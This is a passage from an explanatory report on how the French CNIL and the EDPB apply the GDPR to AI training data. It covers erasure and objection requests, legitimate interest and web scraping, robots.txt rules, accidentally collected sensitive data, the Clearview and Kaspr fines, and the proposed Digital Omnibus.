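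Next, the company uses her link to find the page in its training set. If its legal basis is legitimate interest, she can object, and the company is unlikely to have a compelling reason to keep her address. The company deletes it and notifies anyone who received the dataset. It should also tell her that the current model stays the same.

The developer probably won't retrain a large model immediately for one person, and under the CNIL's guidance it may not have to. But the danger to her is serious, so it can't refuse as it might with a public figure. It should filter the address out now and train the next version on the corrected dataset. The CNIL recommends a general filter that catches private addresses rather than a blacklist of people who have complained, because a blacklist can reveal that a particular person is on it, which she needs to avoid.

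If the company had declared its model anonymous, her letter is also a warning that its analysis may be wrong. The company must consider whether there has been a data breach. If there has, and people are at risk, it has 72 hours to notify the CNIL. In a serious case, the CNIL may require the company to retrain or withdraw the model.

Under the Hamburg view, she could still have demanded a filter and the deletion of her address from the training set. For a chatbot that runs only on the company's servers, the two approaches might give her much the same result in the short term. The difference is greater if the company has published the model for download, because its filter doesn't protect her from people who run their own copies. The CNIL wants developers to supply updated versions and encourage users to delete old ones. It also has a tool, updated in August 2026, that traces models derived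 from downloadable ones. The tool might help her find other models to ask about, but she would still have to persuade each developer to act.

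## June 2025 to 2026: legitimate interest and web scraping after his departure

The CNIL's rules on erasure and objection assume that the developer already had a legal basis for using the data. Companies that train on the open web usually rely on legitimate interest, but the CNIL left the conditions for it out of its first how-to sheets.

The CNIL opened a consultation on draft sheets about legitimate interest and web scraping on 10 June 2024, while Dutheillet de Lamothe ran its staff. It published the final sheets on 19 June 2025, under his successor. No remark by him on legitimate interest as a legal basis has turned up. He said in Paris that public data remain personal data, which explains why a scraper needs a legal basis but does not establish which one applies.

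The CNIL's general position dates from his time there. In its English announcement of the consultation in July 2024, the CNIL called legitimate interest the most appropriate legal basis in the general case and said developers could scrape the web under close supervision. The English sheets dated 5 January 2026 are translations of the June 2025 texts, so they don't mark a new position.

### Why the CNIL doesn't insist on consent

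The CNIL considers consent often the best legal basis when people provide their data directly and can freely refuse, but accepts that developers often can't obtain consent from people they have no contact with. The EDPB agrees in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted in July 2026. It adds that developers can't treat a website's failure to forbid scraping as consent from the site's users.

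During the CNIL's consultation, civil society groups asked it to require consent, arguing that data from people who had agreed would be enough to train models. The CNIL replied that no legal basis ranks above another, and that developers need consent when they can't meet the conditions of legitimate interest.

This answers the legal objection, but not the factual one that data from volunteers might be enough. If it were, scraping would be unnecessary and legitimate interest wouldn't cover it. Volunteer data seems unlikely to be enough for the largest language models, which train on trillions of words, but it is more plausible that it would be for a narrow product such as a speech recogniser.

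### The three conditions

To be legitimate, an interest must be lawful, precisely defined and real rather than speculative, according to the CNIL's *Relying on the legal basis of legitimate interests* (2026). Examples include scientific research, fraud detection and offering a chatbot to users. The EDPB had already accepted chatbots and fraud detection in Opinion 28/2024. An interest doesn't count if the planned system is unrelated to the organisation's activities, or if nobody could legally deploy it.

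Making money can be a legitimate interest. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in October 2024, in a case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors. The processing must still be necessary and proportionate.

Some companies wanted the development of a general-purpose model to count as a legitimate interest in itself, while researchers and civil society groups found that too vague. The CNIL now asks developers to say at least whether their aim is commercial, public or scientific, and whether the model is for their own use or for others. Developers can do that in one sentence of a privacy policy, so this condition will stop very few companies.

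**The processing must be necessary.** The developer must have no less intrusive way to achieve its aim. It should consider whether it needs data about people at all, and whether it must keep the data in a form that identifies anyone. For example, a company building a weapon detector can train it partly on computer-generated images, so that it collects fewer pictures of real people who appear to be committing a crime.

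One respondent argued that collecting large volumes of data for "AI development" could never rely on legitimate interest. The CNIL disagreed, since it had already accepted very large datasets under the data minimisation principle. The condition therefore affects how a developer scrapes more than whether it may scrape. The EDPB's draft suggests that narrow collection criteria may be crucial, but such criteria are hard to write for a general-purpose model, which could learn something from almost any page.

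**The effect on people must not be disproportionate.** The developer weighs its system's benefits against its possible harms. A speech recogniser that helps disabled people fill in official forms carries more weight than a product that benefits only its owner. The harms include leaks, memorisation, fake pornographic images of real people, and self-censorship by people who feel watched. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB also counted people's interest in keeping control of their data.

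Much depends on what people can reasonably expect. Many respondents said nobody could have foreseen this use of their posts before ChatGPT came out in 2022. The CNIL declined to adopt a general rule and listed factors instead, such as the kind of website, its restrictions on scraping, and whether anyone can read the post or only the writer's friends.

These factors work poorly for old posts, because most apply the same way to a forum post from 2009 as to one from 2025. The test is also somewhat circular, because people come to expect scraping as more companies do it. Time limits on collection would help, but the EDPB only suggests them as one possible safeguard.

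If the balance is against the developer, additional safeguards can tip it. They must go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so ordinary data security doesn't count. A developer might:

- let people object in advance without giving a reason, whereas the GDPR's own right to object depends on their situation;
- replace names with pseudonyms soon after collection;
- remove duplicates and rare records to limit memorisation;
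- open a help desk where people can report that a model has repeated their data.

Some uses still need consent. In one of the CNIL's examples, an online coaching service wants to train a chatbot on its clients' conversations with their coaches. The clients expect confidentiality, so the company must ask for their consent.

### What the scraping sheet requires

The CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026) says the GDPR doesn't prohibit web scraping as such, but that each case needs its own analysis. Hogan Lovells' *Development of an AI system*, a law firm's summary of the French original, separates compulsory measures from recommended ones.

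| | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| **Choice of data** | Set precise criteria beforehand and filter out unnecessary categories, such as bank or location data | Take only pages that people can read without an account and that their writers know to be public |
| **Intrusive websites** | If filters can't remove such data, leave out the types of site that contain them, such as those mainly for minors | Keep a standing list of excluded sites, such as health forums, pornographic sites and family-tree databases |
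| **Websites that refuse** | Respect robots.txt files and CAPTCHAs | Respect refusals in the terms of use too |
| **After collection** | Delete irrelevant data as soon as they come to light | Anonymise or pseudonymise the rest immediately |
| **People's control** | Meet the GDPR's ordinary duties on information and rights | Publicise the scraping widely and let people object beforehand |

The recommended measures are less optional than the word suggests, because a developer may need some of them to pass the balancing test.

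The robots.txt rule is the most important change from the drafts. A robots.txt file lists the parts of a website that automated visitors should leave alone, and a CAPTCHA is a test meant to let only humans through. In the 2024 draft, the CNIL only recommended respecting a site's refusal to be scraped. After the consultation, it made this compulsory for refusals expressed through these two tools, because they are widespread and clear. Respecting a refusal in a site's terms of use remained a recommendation, though developers must still follow any terms that bind them as a contract. One respondent had said that software couldn't reliably detect a refusal written in terms of use.

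The rule is easy to follow and check, but it protects people only indirectly, because the website's owner decides whether to block scrapers and the forum users who write the posts have no say. *S'opposer à la collecte de données par des robots moissonneurs* (2026), a dossier from the CNIL's own digital laboratory, describes methods of refusing scraping as fallible and unsuited to personal data.

### Sensitive data collected by accident

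The GDPR forbids processing sensitive data without a specific exception, even if a scraper collected it by accident. One exception covers data that people have clearly and deliberately made public about themselves, so it doesn't cover a post in which someone describes a neighbour's illness.

The CNIL gets around this by relying on a 2019 Court of Justice ruling, which held that the ban applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The CNIL reasons that a developer that takes serious steps to avoid sensitive data doesn't break the law merely because it collects some anyway, but must delete that data as soon as it knows about it.

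Several respondents rejected the comparison. They said the court had taken into account search engines' role in informing the public, which a company training a model doesn't necessarily have. In its draft, the EDPB accepts that the ruling can be relevant to scraping, but not as a general exemption. The developer must show that its processing resembles a search engine's, that it collected the sensitive data unintentionally, that it couldn't easily have identified the data in advance, and that it takes measures to stop the data from spreading. These measures include filtering the model's outputs and constant monitoring.

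The draft doesn't settle the respondents' main objection, which concerned whether training a language model resembles running a search engine. Each developer has to decide that question, and an authority or court may later disagree.

### Clearview and Kaspr

The CNIL's sanctions panel fined two companies for unlawful scraping while Dutheillet de Lamothe was secretary general, though he had no vote in either case.

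The American company Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from public websites, built a search engine that identifies people by their faces, and offered it to police forces. The panel fined the company €20 million in October 2022. Clearview hadn't asked anyone for consent, and it couldn't rely on legitimate interest because people who put a photograph online don't expect it to end up in a facial recognition system for the police.

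Kaspr, a French company, sold a browser extension that gave its customers contact details for people whose LinkedIn profiles they visited. Its database held about 160 million contacts. In December 2024 the panel fined it €240,000. Kaspr had collected contact details that some LinkedIn users had chosen to show only to their connections.

The Clearview and Kaspr cases are easier to decide than one about a language model. Clearview's product was designed to identify people and Kaspr's to help users contact them, whereas a chatbot can usually work without information about who wrote a sentence. The fines therefore offer little guidance on how to treat a developer that collects only freely readable pages and removes the names.

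### A chatbot trained on a home-repair forum

A company wants to sell a chatbot that gives home repair advice. It plans to copy 15 years of posts from a forum it doesn't own. Anyone can read the forum without an account, and the forum doesn't block scrapers.

1. **Legitimate interest.** The company wants to make money from a chatbot that helps people mend their houses. This is lawful, specific and real, so it passes.
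2. **Necessity.** The chatbot needs the questions and answers but not the usernames, profile pages or phone numbers. The company should filter these out and skip the section where members introduce themselves. It should also consider whether manuals and invented dialogues would work as well. They probably wouldn't, because manuals rarely cover what goes wrong in a badly built old house.
3. **Balance.** A question about a leaking tap reveals little about anyone, and the writers meant strangers to read it. But someone may have asked how to fit a ramp for a disabled child, and nobody who posted 15 years ago was thinking of chatbots. The company should name the forum in a public notice, ask its owner to display one too, and let members object without giving a reason. It should wait some time before training and test whether the model repeats posts.

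With those safeguards, the company has a good case under the CNIL's guidance. The forum's owner would have a better one, because it can put a notice and an opt-out link on its home page. The CNIL gives a similar example of a social network that trains a chatbot on its users' public posts, and says the balancing test will generally favour the network. If the forum's owner hadn't initially told users about training, it would also have to check that this purpose is compatible with the original one.

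If the forum blocks scrapers through robots.txt, the outside company must not scrape it, however harmless the posts are. If the forum is about recovering from surgery, the company would be handling health data throughout and could hardly call that accidental. A woman who described her operation there under her own name may have deliberately made the information public. But the CNIL recommends excluding health forums by default, and the company would struggle to show that every writer had done the same as her.

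### The dispute over mass scraping

In May 2024 the Dutch data protection authority said that scraping by companies and private individuals is almost always unlawful. It reasoned in part that a purely commercial interest can't be legitimate. The Court of Justice rejected that view five months later in the tennis case, which had begun with a fine from the same authority.

Other reasons for a strict approach remain after the ruling. Some respondents to the CNIL's consultation wanted to ban scraping, or at least to rule out legitimate interest as its legal basis, because of its scale and because people don't expect it. One civil society association argued that developers can't distinguish sensitive data, or the data of people who have objected, from the other data they collect, and that they should not process personal data from the web on a large scale until they can.

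This objection is hard to answer. The CNIL accepts that filters sometimes fail and tells developers to leave out whole types of website in those cases. That reduces the problem, but people also mention illnesses on sites that would not be left out, such as car forums. The CNIL has in effect decided to tolerate some unlawful material in a dataset as long as the developer makes an effort to keep it out.

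Lawyers have noticed a similar gap in the EDPB's draft. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) praises the draft for admitting that a developer may not know what it has collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it, but says the requirements don't always reflect this. Campaigners who want stricter rules and developers who want looser ones could both use this point. The American privacy group EPIC has told the EDPB to go further.

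Businesses, trade bodies, and law or consulting firms submitted 43 of the 62 responses to the CNIL's consultation, and civil society associations submitted three. Several respondents said deleting irrelevant data from such large collections would be disproportionate, and asked what "irrelevant" could mean for a general-purpose model. Many said that lists of people who refuse scraping wouldn't work, since developers can't identify the people in their data. Others argued that a right to object without giving a reason goes beyond the GDPR. Some saw access to web data as a matter of fair competition with companies that had already scraped it.

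The question about irrelevant data is good, and the CNIL never really answers it for general-purpose models. The complaint about objections is weaker, because the CNIL offers the unconditional right to object as a way to pass the balancing test rather than as a universal duty. The CNIL also made some concessions. It suspended its plan for a voluntary register of scrapers, which many of the companies opposed, and dropped a recommendation to collect only data that people had "manifestly" made public.

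Zyte's *Why Europe's new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* (2026) criticises the robots.txt rule, arguing that turning a 30-year-old technical standard into a legal barrier will disenfranchise users and create accidental monopolies. Zyte sells scraping services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it is right that the file records the website operator's wishes and not the user's.

### The law by December 2026

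Dutheillet de Lamothe had told the Paris councillors to expect the EDPB to contradict the CNIL on some point. So far, the EDPB has mostly agreed with the CNIL on scraping. Its draft includes an example of a text generator trained on freely accessible pages with several safeguards, which matches the CNIL's own example almost word for word. The CNIL had said in June 2025 that it was actively involved in the drafting.

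The EDPB's draft is stricter than the CNIL's advice about sources. A developer that can't list every website it scraped should list as many as it can, describe the types it has left out and explain why. The CNIL allows a developer that used many sites to list only categories. If the final version keeps the stricter rule, some companies that followed the CNIL's advice will have to rewrite their notices. The EDPB closed its consultation on the draft on 30 October 2026.

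On 10 November it adopted the final version of its general guidance on legitimate interest, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026). The guidelines confirm the three conditions and say that controllers should assess and document them before they start processing personal data. They also say that controllers should treat legitimate interest neither as a last resort nor as an automatic choice.

A German court has also accepted legitimate interest as a legal basis for AI training. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta from training on adults' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. It ruled in urgent proceedings, where courts examine a case less thoroughly than in a full trial.

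To put the matter beyond doubt, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025. This package of amendments to EU digital laws would add provisions on AI training to the GDPR. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that a new article in their text would let controllers process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. People would keep a right to object, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the position, though the German complaints that Rudl describes concern cookies and the lack of a prior impact assessment.

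The article refers back to the existing legal basis and its conditions, so campaigners may be going too far when they call it a blanket permission. But it would make it much harder to argue in court that training on scraped data always needs consent. The privacy group noyb called it the "digital expropriation" of Europeans. Member states have only agreed on a negotiating position, though noyb said they had "passed" a change to the GDPR.

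Parliament is expected to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. In early October, Parliament's political camps were still far apart, according to Stroebele Romero (2026) in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*.
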